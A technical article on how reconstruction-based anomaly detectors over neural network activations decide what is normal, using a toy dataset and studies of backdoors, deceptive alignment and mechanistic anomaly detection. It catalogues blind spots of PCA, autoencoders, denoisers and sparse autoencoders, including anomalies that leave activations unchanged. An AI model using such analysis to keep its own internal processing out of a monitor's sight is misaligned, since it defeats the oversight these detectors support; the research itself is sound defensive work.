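# What reconstruction-based anomaly detectors on network activations treat as normal

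## What a reconstruction detector measures, and five ways to be abnormal

Anomaly detection is the search for observations, such as card payments or machine parts, that depart from some notion of what is normal. Examples of anomalies are rarely plentiful enough to learn from, so the usual approach, as *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes it, is to fit a model to normal data alone and treat large departures from that model as suspect. A reconstruction-based detector does this with a model that must rebuild each observation after passing it through some restriction. Because the model learns only from normal data, it should rebuild normal observations well and anomalous ones badly.

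The same idea applies inside a neural network. A network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A detector on activations uses only these vectors, not the input itself.

### Why look inside the network at all

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, gave the best-known reason in November 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* imagines a diamond in a vault and a network that predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. In every trusted case, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. In a new case, the network may make the same prediction because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. Mechanistic anomaly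 detection means flagging outputs that a model produced by a different internal process than the one it used on trusted inputs.

This is a different goal from spotting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source or distribution than the trusted set. Christiano points out that a network can process an outlier normally and an innocuous input anomalously. ARC hoped to compare outputs against a formal explanation of the network's normal behaviour. Statistics on activations are an easier-to-compute substitute. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) states the hypothesis they rely on, which is that anomalous processing shows up as a statistical outlier. Even a perfect detector of unusual processing would raise some unwanted alarms. For example, if nobody tries to rob the vault in the trusted set, the diamond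 is safe for a new reason the first time the network's plan foils a robber, and a detector may flag that defence as well as tampering.

Researchers mostly test such detectors on backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, note that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively of their own accord, whereas anyone can plant a backdoor and check whether a detector catches it. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares backdoored models to a model that behaves well in training and defects when it finds clues that training is over. The analogy is imperfect because an adversary plants a backdoor, whereas ordinary training would produce the deceptive model.

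The detector also has an easier job than someone who inspects a model at rest, because it receives the triggering input and only has to recognise it. But *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can build a backdoor that no defender with realistic computing time can detect, even when the triggering input arrives. Success on a benchmark therefore shows only that a detector works against the backdoors planted for that benchmark.

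### From trusted examples to a flag

The procedure goes like this:

1. Collect a trusted set, that is, examples assumed normal. Run the network on them and record the activation *h* at a chosen layer.
2. Fit a reconstruction model to those activations.
3. Use the fitted model to give each new activation a score *s*(*h*), higher meaning more anomalous.
4. Set a threshold *t*, typically from the scores of trusted examples kept out of the fitting.
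5. Flag every input whose score exceeds *t*.

Johnston and colleagues followed this outline with several kinds of detector on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of sixteen "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of sixteen "Bob-like" names. Their trusted set held only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test set held hard questions with names of both kinds, none of which appeared in the trusted set, so a detector could not succeed by memorising names. Some detectors separated the two modes of answering well on some tasks, but none did so on all tasks.

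The detectors differ in step 2. A reconstruction model has an encoder, which turns the activation *h* into a set of internal variables *z*, the latents, and a decoder, which turns *z* back into an approximation *ĥ* of the activation. The difference *h* − *ĥ* is the residual, and its squared length, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², is the reconstruction error. Fitting the model means adjusting the encoder and decoder until the average error over the trusted set is as small as the restriction allows.

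A reconstruction model can detect anomalies only if it is restricted. Ruff and colleagues observe that the best unrestricted solution is the identity map, which copies every activation to itself. Its error is zero on both normal data and anomalies. To prevent this copying, the designer can give the model too few latents to copy everything, limit how many are active at once, or add noise that the model must remove. Each restriction amounts to an assumption, called the model's prior, about the shape or probability of normal activations. (In variational autoencoders and flows, two families of models that assign probabilities, "prior" also means the fixed distribution assumed for the latents.) The most common prior is that normal activations lie near a manifold, a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it.

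The score is usually the reconstruction error, but models that assign a probability density *p*(*h*) can use −log *p*(*h*) instead, so that improbable activations score high. Reconstruction error measures how far an activation lies from what the model can rebuild. If a manifold model rebuilds well everywhere along its surface, the error doesn't indicate where on that surface an activation lies. A density can in principle reflect both distance from the surface and position on it.

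The score and threshold define the accepted region, which consists of all activations with *s*(*h*) ≤ *t*. An anomaly inside it is a false negative. Ruff and colleagues describe the ideal region in terms of density, as the smallest region that contains a share 1 − α of the normal data. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and α of 5 per cent, that is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. Raising α shrinks the region, which catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms. A reconstruction model determines its region only indirectly. The fitting objective does not penalize the model for reconstructing activations absent from its training data, so the region can be much larger than necessary to cover the normal data, and can even be unbounded.

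Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*). This area equals the probability that a random anomaly scores as more anomalous than a random normal example, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC averages over all anomalies, it can hide a detector's failure on one kind. If a detector ranks every anomaly of one kind above all normal examples but ranks anomalies of another kind at random, its AUROC on an even mixture of the two is 0.75, the same as that of a detector that scores 0.75 on each kind.

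### Three coordinates and five test points

A small artificial data set makes such blind spots easy to see. Each activation has three coordinates. Half of the normal activations lie near the first axis and half near the second. Each one's size along its axis is drawn from N(5,1), a Gaussian with mean 5 and variance 1, and every coordinate also receives noise with standard deviation 0.1. We can think of the two axes as features that the network computes, with exactly one active at a time. The third coordinate contains only noise.

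Before any reconstruction model comes in, a much older score already shows how much depends on the prior. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the mean of the trusted set, measured in units of its spread in each direction. With mean μ and covariance matrix Σ it is

√( (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ) ).

Points at equal distance form an ellipsoid (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017, *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*), so a detector built on this score assumes the data form one ellipsoidal cloud. The toy data have mean (2.5, 2.5, 0). The first two coordinates each have variance 6.76, and their covariance is −6.25 because one feature is off when the other is on. The third coordinate has variance 0.01. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant common for image classifiers, which fits a separate mean and covariance to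 each class and keeps the smallest distance. The table gives the distances from both versions for five test points.

| Point | What is abnormal about it | Distance, one cloud | Distance, nearest of two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 0, 2) | a new direction | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| B (50, 0, 0) | a known feature at extreme size | 45.6 | 44.8 |
| C (5, 5, 0) | known features in an unseen combination | 5.0 | 50.0 |
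| D (2.5, 2.5, 0) | the gap between two normal groups | 0.0 | 25.1 |
| E (5, 0, 0) | only the computation behind it | 1.0 | 0.0 |

A normal example typically scores about 1.7 on either version. With one cloud, D counts as the most normal activation possible because it sits exactly on the mean, even though no normal activation falls there. With two groups, it lies 25 units out. Both columns use the same data and differ only in the assumed shape. But the second version needs someone to supply the groups, and language model activations seldom come with such labels.

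The difference between A and B matters for every model with a manifold prior. The standard terms for it come from principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most and models the data with the flat surface they span. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) separates an observation's distance from that surface from its distance along it. If the surface is the plane of the first two axes, A is what statisticians call an orthogonal outlier. Its projection onto the plane is (5, 0, 0), which is indistinguishable from a regular point, so only the residual shows that A is abnormal. B lies on the surface, ten times as far out as usual, and leaves no residual. It is called a good leverage point because it steadies the fit, but someone monitoring a network may still need to flag it.

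*On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020) classifies anomalies by what makes them deviate. In its typology, B is also the simplest kind of outlier, an extreme tail value, like a person reported to be 246 cm tall. C is an unusual combination of values. A height of 182 cm is ordinary and so is a weight of 53 kg, but few people have both, and checking one attribute at a time misses this. In C, each feature has its most typical size, but it is abnormal for both to be on.

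D looks like a weaker C, with the activation falling between the groups and each feature at half its usual strength. In the typology, this is an isolated intermediate value when a single number falls in the gap, and an enclosed point when normal data surround the anomaly, as with a point in the middle of a ring. D raises a separate difficulty because methods that look for extremes often miss such cases, which are not extreme in the sense those methods measure.

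A, B, C and D each lie at least twenty standard deviations from the nearest group, so anyone who knew the true distribution of the toy data could easily detect them. A detector that misses one does so because its prior is wrong about these data. In practice nobody knows the distribution, and knowing one kind of anomaly in advance may not help detect others. When Li and colleagues selected the directions in an image classifier's activations that best exposed one set of OOD images, detection of that set improved but detection of other sets got worse.

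### Why E escapes

A better prior would not help with E, because this kind of detector computes its score from the activation alone. If a trusted input and an abnormal one both produce (5, 0, 0), they get the same score, so any threshold flags both or passes both. If a whole class of anomalies produces activations with the same distribution as normal ones, every score computed from the activations has an AUROC of 0.5.

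Heavy overlap between normal and anomalous activations harms detection nearly as much as exact coincidence. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on only aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs. The classifier had no reason to learn what separates dogs from cats, their activations overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537. Because a poor result could be due to the Mahalanobis distance rather than the activations, they ran a further experiment on four larger image classifiers. They trained a linear classifier directly on normal and OOD activations, an advantage no real detector has, and it still could not separate the two cleanly on the harder image sets. A nonlinear classifier might have done somewhat better, so this result only estimates the upper limit on detection performance.

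An abnormal computation can produce a normal activation because layers discard information. Keenan and colleagues give the example of an image network that outputs "airplane" either because it detected the features of an airplane or because someone added a checkerboard trigger to the picture. Near the output, where little information remains except the answer, the activations may be the same in both cases.

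E is invisible only relative to the particular vector the detector reads, so moving the detector can reveal it. In a simple layered network, the complete activation of one layer determines everything that comes after it. If two inputs have the same activation there, the abnormal part must have happened earlier, and a detector on an earlier layer might find an A or a C. In a language model, one token's activation determines less of what follows, because later layers also use information from other tokens. Keenan and colleagues use the network's weights instead of its activations. They make many small changes to the weights and measure whether the network's loss on a new input rises and falls together with its loss on trusted ones. Two inputs that share an activation at one layer can still differ on that measure if they reached it through different weights.

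In its vault argument, ARC conjectures that it may be impossible for a robber to take the diamond while the camera picture stays the same for the normal reason. If so, a theft always changes the computation in some way, but the change may not appear in the activation that a given detector reads.

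## Dense models: principal components and bottleneck autoencoders

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest reconstruction model, and Ruff and colleagues treat it as the default baseline. It models the trusted set with a flat surface. A bottleneck autoencoder uses neural networks instead, so its surface can bend, and it has fewer latents than the activation has coordinates. Both models are dense, meaning that every latent can contribute to every reconstruction.

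### The slab that PCA accepts

Let μ be the mean of the trusted set and *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ its principal directions, which are perpendicular unit vectors in order of decreasing variance. An activation has the coordinate *z*ⱼ = *v*ⱼᵀ(*h* − μ) along each of them. PCA keeps the first *k* coordinates as latents and discards the others, so the reconstruction is

*ĥ* = μ + *z*₁*v*₁ + … + *z*ₖ*v*ₖ.

The residual is the part of *h* − μ that lies along the discarded directions, and the reconstruction error is

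‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² = *z*²ₖ₊₁ + … + *z*²ₙ.

The first *k* coordinates don't appear in this formula, so moving an activation any distance along a kept direction doesn't change its reconstruction error. The region accepted at threshold *t* is therefore unbounded. If PCA discards a single direction, the region is the slab between two parallel planes, each √*t* from the centre. If it discards several, the region is all points within √*t* of a flat *k*-dimensional surface.

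Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, use this to prove that PCA can miss anomalies arbitrarily far from all the data. They start at the edge of the trusted set's projection onto the surface and move outward along it. PCA reconstructs every point on this path exactly, while the distance to the nearest trusted example grows without limit. A linear autoencoder at its best fit behaves the same way. Its encoder multiplies by the principal directions and then by some invertible matrix, and its decoder undoes that matrix, so together they compute the PCA projection. Bias terms only reproduce the subtraction of the mean.

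The squared Mahalanobis distance uses the same coordinates but keeps all of them, dividing each *z*ⱼ² by the variance in that direction. This suggests adding a distance computed on the latents to the reconstruction error. Bouman and Heskes trace one version to Denouden and colleagues, who proposed a latent Mahalanobis distance in 2018. For PCA, adding this distance turns the slab into a bounded region. Ruff and colleagues describe a probabilistic form of PCA that has a similar effect because it fits a Gaussian whose density falls off along the surface as well as away from it.

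### How many components to keep

In the toy data, where one of two features is active at a time, the first principal direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, has variance 13.01 and mainly shows which feature is active. The second, (1, 1, 0)/√2, has variance 0.51 and shows how strongly it is active. The third is the noise axis, with variance 0.01. The table gives the reconstruction error of the five test points with two components and with one. The last column gives the squared distance to the nearer feature axis.

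| Point | What is abnormal about it | Two components | One component | Nearer feature axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 0, 2) | a new direction | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B (50, 0, 0) | a known feature at extreme size | 0 | 1,012.5 | 0 |
| C (5, 5, 0) | known features in an unseen combination | 0 | 12.5 | 25 |
| D (2.5, 2.5, 0) | the gap between two normal groups | 0 | 0 | 6.25 |
| E (5, 0, 0) | only the computation behind it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
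| Average normal activation | nothing | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

With two components, the surface is the plane of the two features. Only A has an error, 400 times the normal average, because the other four points lie in the plane. With one component, the surface shrinks to the line through the centres of the two groups. B and C are now far from it, but D still scores zero because it lies on the line, exactly halfway between the groups.

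Keeping fewer components does not necessarily make the detector stricter. The single-component model also discards normal variation in strength, so the average error on normal activations rises 52-fold while A's error stays at 4. At a threshold of about 3.4, which gives a false alarm on one normal activation in 100, the detector flags A, B and C. At about 5.5, which gives one false alarm in 1,000, it accepts A. The accepted region is still unbounded. For example, the point (50, −45, 0) lies on the line and scores zero, even though both features have absurd sizes.

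A common way to choose *k* is to keep enough components to explain a set share of the variance. Here one component explains 96 per cent and two explain 99.9 per cent, so a 95 per cent rule keeps one, a 99 per cent rule keeps two, and the resulting detectors miss different anomalies. No choice of *k* flags D, because D is the mean of the trusted set and PCA always reconstructs the mean perfectly. Adding a latent Mahalanobis distance catches B but still gives D a score of zero, because that distance is measured from the mean.

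Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, reply to Bouman and Heskes with a geometric account of these misses. If each normal group fills its own flat surface, the detector should accept only the union of those surfaces. A linear model can't do this, because a linear map that returns *a* and *b* unchanged must also return *a* + *b* unchanged. It has to accept everything the groups' directions span together, which Yamaç and colleagues call the join. They call the resulting misses join blindness. In the toy data, the union is the two feature axes and the join is the whole plane. C and D lie in the join but outside the union, so they score zero with two components and have clear errors in the last column.

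That column shows what an ideal model of the union would give. Even that model reconstructs B, because B lies on the first axis. A model can capture exactly which features occur together without limiting their size.

The same analysis predicts the opposite failure when a model has too little capacity. The model drops directions that only some groups use, and normal examples that need those directions then have high reconstruction error. The higher error on normal examples in the one-component column is a mild case of this.

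### What bending the surface changes

A nonlinear autoencoder could follow the union, but its behaviour away from the trusted activations depends on how it happens to extrapolate. Bouman and Heskes examined this first on two-dimensional data, where they could map the error everywhere. They used three datasets: 100 points from one Gaussian cloud, 100 points from each of two clouds, and 100 points from a noisy parabola. Most of their autoencoders had a single latent unit between two hidden layers of five units each. They marked regions with a mean squared error under 0.1 as almost perfectly reconstructed.

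With ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, the network trained on the single cloud reconstructed points almost perfectly in a region well outside the data, with lower error than in much of the area the data occupied. Training on the parabola produced even larger regions of this kind, both in the small network and in a deeper one. These regions arise because no further ReLU unit switches on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network becomes linear there and has the same problem as PCA. The error may grow again farther out because of a mismatch between encoder and decoder, so the region need not extend forever.

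With sigmoid units, which level off at large inputs, the region of low error around a single cloud stayed bounded. With two clouds, a strip of low error appeared between them where their sigmoids overlapped. No point in the strip had lower error than all the normal data, but a substantial part of the strip had lower error than many normal points. The ReLU network also reconstructed points well in an area between the clouds.

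Some bridging is hard to avoid because a continuous decoder maps a connected latent space to a connected surface, so a model that reconstructs two separate groups must also produce some outputs between them. In the toy data, a decoder with one latent could join the groups along the straight line through D or along the two axes through the origin, and both curves fit the trusted set equally well.

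The image experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with only two latents on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They took a grid of points in latent space, decoded each into an image, passed the image through the autoencoder and measured its reconstruction error. One image, decoded from a point outside the range of the trusted latents, resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014. The lowest error for any training image was 8.47. A second autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its lowest error for a training image was 1.61.

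These images came from the model's own decoder, so they prove that the model accepts some anomalies but don't indicate how often it would accept a real one. Yamaç and colleagues reproduced the autoencoder for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other seven, where it reached an AUROC of 0.866, so it ranked most real anomalies correctly. The failures Bouman and Heskes found also varied with the random seed and the choice of digits, and some low-error regions vanished in one pass through the training data and returned in the next. One region, at the edge of the 1s, was harmless because it contained an unusually slanted 1, which a good detector should accept. Anyone fitting such a model can run the same grid search, and Bouman and Heskes suggest using gradient-based optimisation instead for larger latent spaces.

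Real anomalies can fall almost entirely inside the accepted region, as an example from physics shows. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained an autoencoder on eight measurements of simulated particle jets from top quarks. The anomalies were simulated jets containing hypothetical dark matter. The AUROC rose early in training, then fell to about 0.5 as the error on normal jets approached its minimum. Narrowing the bottleneck from six latents to five, four, three or two made no real difference. A low error on normal data is therefore no evidence that the detector works, and training longer to reduce that error can make detection worse.

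### Distances and memories in latent space

Adding a latent distance is less dependable when the encoder is nonlinear. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances and densities in latent space sometimes fail, because anomalies can lie close to normal data there. A latent distance would probably catch the one of their two MNIST examples that was outside the trusted range, but it would have more difficulty with the blend of 0 and 1, which lay where the two classes meet. The encoder also maps many inputs to the same latents, so a normal position in latent space is weak evidence that the input is normal.

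Better reconstruction of normal data can also remove the difference that a latent distance depends on. Yamaç and colleagues expect that as a model comes closer to projecting everything onto the normal groups, it will move anomalies towards those groups as well. They tested 32 configurations of an MNIST autoencoder, and in 30 of them all four of their indicators showed anomalies moving closer to the normal groups in the more compact representation.

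Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, restrict what reaches the decoder instead. Their autoencoder stores *N* vectors, *m*₁ to *m*_N, which it learns during training along with the encoder and decoder. For each input it compares the encoder's output with every stored vector, converts the similarities into weights, and gives the decoder the weighted average

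*ẑ* = *w*₁*m*₁ + … + *w*_N*m*_N.

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so *ẑ* lies in the convex hull of the memory, the smallest convex region that contains all the stored vectors. This prevents the decoder from extrapolating. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection*, build on this geometry by training their model so that most normal encodings lie inside the hull and anomalous ones lie outside it.

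But a convex hull includes the gaps between groups. Suppose a memory for the toy data held just the two group centres, (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0), and compared raw activations with them. It would reconstruct B as a vector no larger than 5, giving a huge error. D is equally similar to both centres, so the memory would average them and reproduce D exactly. Gong and colleagues recognise that a complicated mixture of many stored vectors can rebuild an anomaly, so they set small weights to zero and add a training penalty that favours using few vectors. Allowing only one vector would make D detectable, but every normal activation would then have to match a stored example.

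Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, point out that adding a memory to an autoencoder limits generalisation and can raise the error on normal inputs. Bouman and Heskes add that it makes training considerably more complex. Yamaç and colleagues list an average AUROC of 0.585 for the memory autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with one class at a time treated as normal. The model by Yang, Zhang and colleagues scores 0.653.

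### Denoising and the slope of the density

A denoising autoencoder needs no bottleneck. During training it receives an activation plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² and must return the clean activation. Under squared error, the best answer is the average of all clean activations that could have produced the noisy one, with more weight on those that are nearby and common. If normal activations are denser on one side, the average shifts to that side. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, prove that for small noise the shift is

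*ĥ* − *h* ≈ σ² ∇log *p*(*h*),

where ∇log *p* is the gradient of the log density, the direction and steepness of its fastest rise. The reconstruction error is then about σ⁴‖∇log *p*(*h*)‖². It measures how steep the density is at an activation, and says nothing directly about how high it is.

For one Gaussian cloud this works well. The log-density gets steeper all the way out, so the accepted region is a bounded ellipsoid and the slab disappears. With several groups, the slope can vanish in places where hardly any data lie. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) notes that the error can be small at a local maximum of the density, but also at a minimum or a saddle point. Alain and Bengio demonstrated this with 10,000 points along a spiral. On either side of the halfway line between two arms, the trained model moved points towards the nearer arm, so the error fell to almost nothing where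 the shifts reversed direction. They argue that the same happens with other regularised autoencoders whenever a sparse region separates dense ones.

In the toy data, an exact denoiser with very little noise would flag A, B, C and D, because the density is steep at all four. It would still fail to flag points near (0.05, 0.05, 0), where both features are off, even though that location is about five standard deviations from either group and the density there is about a hundred-thousandth of its peak.

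With more noise, the denoiser follows the slope of a blurred density. At a noise standard deviation of 1, the blind spot, where the error is zero, moves to about (1.7, 1.7, 0), much closer to D. D's error falls to 0.76, and about one in twelve clean normal activations scores higher, so a threshold that allows 5 per cent false alarms would classify D as normal.

Very small noise also has a practical drawback, because the model then trains only on points extremely close to the data. The theorem describes an ideal model with unlimited capacity and examples, but Alain and Bengio report that real models can behave strangely farther from the data, and can create false peaks there and move any nearby point towards them. The designer has to trade accuracy near the data against coverage away from it.

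Lamb, Binas and colleagues made an early application of this idea to activations in *Fortified Networks* (2018). They inserted denoising autoencoders between the layers of image classifiers, mainly to clean up activations that an attacker had disturbed. They also proposed and tested the reconstruction error as a heuristic warning signal, while acknowledging that it is zero wherever the density is stationary.

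On MNIST, they compared the total error on attacked images with the total on clean ones as they shrank the autoencoder. The ratio stayed fairly constant when the autoencoder worked on hidden activations, but fell rapidly towards zero when it worked on pixels. They also monitored a small recurrent language model as it generated text from its own output and drifted away from its training data. The error was 1.03 times the normal level after 50 characters, 1.12 times after 180 and 1.34 times after 300. These are ratios of totals, so they don't show how well a threshold would separate individual cases.

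Lamb and colleagues also recommended using autoencoders at several layers. They reasoned that abnormal points should be easier to recognise in deeper layers, where the normal data have a simpler shape, but that earlier layers may already have turned an adversarial input into an ordinary-looking activation.

### Training the model to rebuild less

The remaining repairs change the training objective to penalise the model for accurately reconstructing inputs that it should reconstruct badly. Yamaç and colleagues call their version push and pull. They disturb a normal example *s* to get *s̃*, then train the model so that its output for *s̃* is close to *s* and also at least a minimum distance from *s̃*, which grows with the size of the disturbance. Without the distance requirement, the method is ordinary denoising.

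On the digits 4, 5 and 7, increasing the latents from two to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, so the original bottleneck was too narrow. Push and pull raised it to 0.897. Adding a second autoencoder, trained the same way on the latents of the first, raised it to 0.909, and masking and a sparsity penalty raised it to 0.929. The two stages caught different digits. An 8 had a large reconstruction error in the image but a small one in the latents, while a 1 was reconstructed almost exactly by the first stage and detected by the second.

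The gain was much larger when they trained on clean photographs and tested on degraded ones. Over 16 settings, the average AUROC was 0.504 for a plain autoencoder and 0.941 for the full method. The training disturbances included artificial blur and noise but not rain or underwater scenes, which the method also detected. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC averaged only 0.717, even though the researchers selected models on a validation set that contained anomalies. Their guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of the disturbances they sample, so gaps can remain elsewhere.

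Yoon and colleagues have the model find its own mistakes. Their normalized autoencoder treats the reconstruction error as an energy and defines a probability density from it,

*p*(*h*) = exp(−‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²/*T*) / Ω,

where *T* is a scaling constant and Ω makes the total probability equal one. Because the total is fixed, assigning more probability to one region takes it away from others. Each training step lowers the error on real data and raises it on samples drawn from the model's own density. Those samples come from wherever the error is low, so an anomaly that the model rebuilds well should eventually turn up among them and lose its good reconstruction.

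They tested this on MNIST by training on nine digits and treating the tenth as the anomaly. A plain autoencoder averaged an AUROC of 0.677. With 1 as the missing digit, it scored 0.131, meaning it usually rebuilt 1s better than the digits it had trained on. This is a natural example of C, because the other digits contain enough strokes to assemble a 1. The normalized autoencoder averaged 0.955 and scored 0.919 on the 1s. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal data, it raised the AUROC for plain grey images from 0.006 to 0.963.

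These results depend on how the samples are drawn. A standard method starts each search at a training example and takes a few random steps, so it seldom reaches distant regions that the autoencoder reconstructs well. With that method, the MNIST average was 0.679, no better than a plain autoencoder. Yoon and colleagues got their gains by starting from decoder outputs, where the error is usually low. The model must also be nonlinear. Yoon and colleagues show that a linear normalized autoencoder reduces to a Gaussian, which would again make D the most normal activation on the toy data.

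Bouman and Heskes cite this approach as an example of the constraint that ordinary training lacks. The CMS Collaboration found it hard to train on the jet data. In the original version, the errors on real and sampled jets diverged. A modified objective stopped this, and detection improved for about 4,000 passes through the data. After that, the model began to reconstruct anomalies again, but the average errors on real and sampled jets stayed equal, so they did not reveal the problem.

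CMS therefore trained the model to minimise the Wasserstein distance between real and sampled jets, which is the average distance the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. Training became stable, and the model detected anomalies best when this distance was smallest, so the researchers could decide when to stop training without using any anomalies. The model also performed as well with every hidden layer wider than the input, which shows that a bottleneck is not essential if something else limits what the model can rebuild. Training can take up to ten times as long as for the original normalized autoencoder.

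The number of dimensions is a greater obstacle for activations. CMS notes that the error in estimating a Wasserstein distance from *n* samples can shrink as slowly as *n*^(−1/*d*) in *d* dimensions. A million samples reduce that factor to 0.18 for the eight jet measurements, but only to 0.997 for an activation with 4,096 coordinates. CMS suggests averaging the distance over many one-dimensional projections, which avoids this problem, but its experiments use the exact distance in eight dimensions.

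## Sparse autoencoders: normal means a few known features at a time

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) limits how many latents are active at once instead of using a narrow bottleneck. It has more latents than the activation has coordinates, often many times more. Researchers developed SAEs for language models to interpret them, hoping that each latent would correspond to one recognisable feature, such as a monument or text in Hebrew. An SAE used as a detector has a prior, which the dense models lack, that a normal activation is a sum of a few directions from a long, fixed list.

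### Three encoders and what they assume

An SAE with *m* latents processes an activation *h* in three steps:

*v* = *W*ᵀ*h* + *b*

*z* = *g*(*v*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c*. The columns of *D* are unit vectors that together form the dictionary. The function *g* sets most latents to zero, and the three common variants differ in how it does so.

| Variant | Value of latent *z*ᵢ | Penalty added to the reconstruction error |
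|---|---|---|
| ReLU | *v*ᵢ if positive, otherwise 0 | λ times the sum of the latents |
| JumpReLU | *v*ᵢ if above a learned threshold θᵢ, otherwise 0 | λ times the number of active latents |
| TopK | *v*ᵢ if positive and among the *k* largest, otherwise 0 | none, because *k* already caps the number |

The ReLU penalty causes reconstruction error even on normal activations. Suppose an activation contains a single feature of size *a*. The sum (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z* is smallest at *z* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. The SAE therefore drops features weaker than λ/2, which helps against noise, but it reconstructs every stronger feature too small by λ/2, leaving a squared error of λ²/4. JumpReLU keeps the threshold and avoids the shrinkage because its penalty does not depend on how large an active latent is.

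*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each *g* is built from projections, which replace a point with the nearest member of a permitted set. For ReLU, the permitted set contains every code *z* without negative entries. For TopK, the code must also have at most *k* non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a step function *H*, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise: *z* = ReLU(*v* − θ) + θ*H*(*v* − θ). If one half is added to its input, *H* is also a projection, onto the codes that contain only zeros and ones.

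The permitted set and *W* determine the region of activation space in which each latent is active. A latent can stand for a single concept only if that region matches the shape of the concept's activations. With ReLU and JumpReLU, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so using these encoders assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others. With TopK, a latent is active only if its pre-activation is among the *k* largest, and the region is a union of pyramids with their tips at the origin. Using TopK therefore assumes that concepts differ in angle. Because *k* is the same for every input, it also assumes that every concept occupies the same number of dimensions.

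Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial clusters. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents picked out a linearly separable cluster with a perfect F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 1. They scored at most 0.5 on a cluster nearer the origin that no straight line could isolate. The researchers also tested five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded that cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the larger clusters.

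This makes *k* hard to choose for a TopK detector. If *k* is 8, normal activations from the 126-dimensional cluster have large residuals and cause false alarms. If *k* is 128, an activation from the 6-dimensional cluster leaves more than a hundred latents free to reconstruct anomalous content.

### The five test points again

Suppose an SAE for the toy data has learned the true dictionary, the two feature axes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with *W* = *D* and no biases. The table gives its squared error when it can use one latent and when it can use two. The last column counts the latents above a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, which is five standard deviations of the noise.

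| Point | What is abnormal about it | Error, *k* = 1 | Error, *k* = 2 | Features above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 0, 2) | a new direction | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B (50, 0, 0) | a known feature at extreme size | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C (5, 5, 0) | known features in an unseen combination | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| D (2.5, 2.5, 0) | the gap between two normal groups | 6.25 | 0 | 2 |
| E (5, 0, 0) | only the computation behind it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
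| Average normal activation | nothing | 0.02 | 0.015 | 1 |

With *k* = 1, the SAE accepts points on the two feature axes but not the rest of the plane they span, which no linear model could do. C and D therefore stand out clearly. Because latents cannot be negative, the SAE accepts only the non-negative half of each axis. The point (−5, 0, 0) has an error of 25, whereas PCA with two components reconstructs it exactly.

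At a threshold of about 0.09, which gives one false alarm in 100, the accepted region is two tubes of radius 0.3, one around each positive half-axis. The tubes never end, so B passes. They also meet at the origin, so an activation with both features off has zero error, although normal activations hardly ever come near the origin.

With *k* = 2, the SAE reconstructs the whole quadrant between the half-axes, so the errors of C and D vanish. Normal activations have one latent above 0.5, C and D have two, and the origin has none, so a score that counts latents above 0.5 can still separate all three points from normal activations. The threshold is needed because noise alone would otherwise make the second latent active on half of the normal activations.

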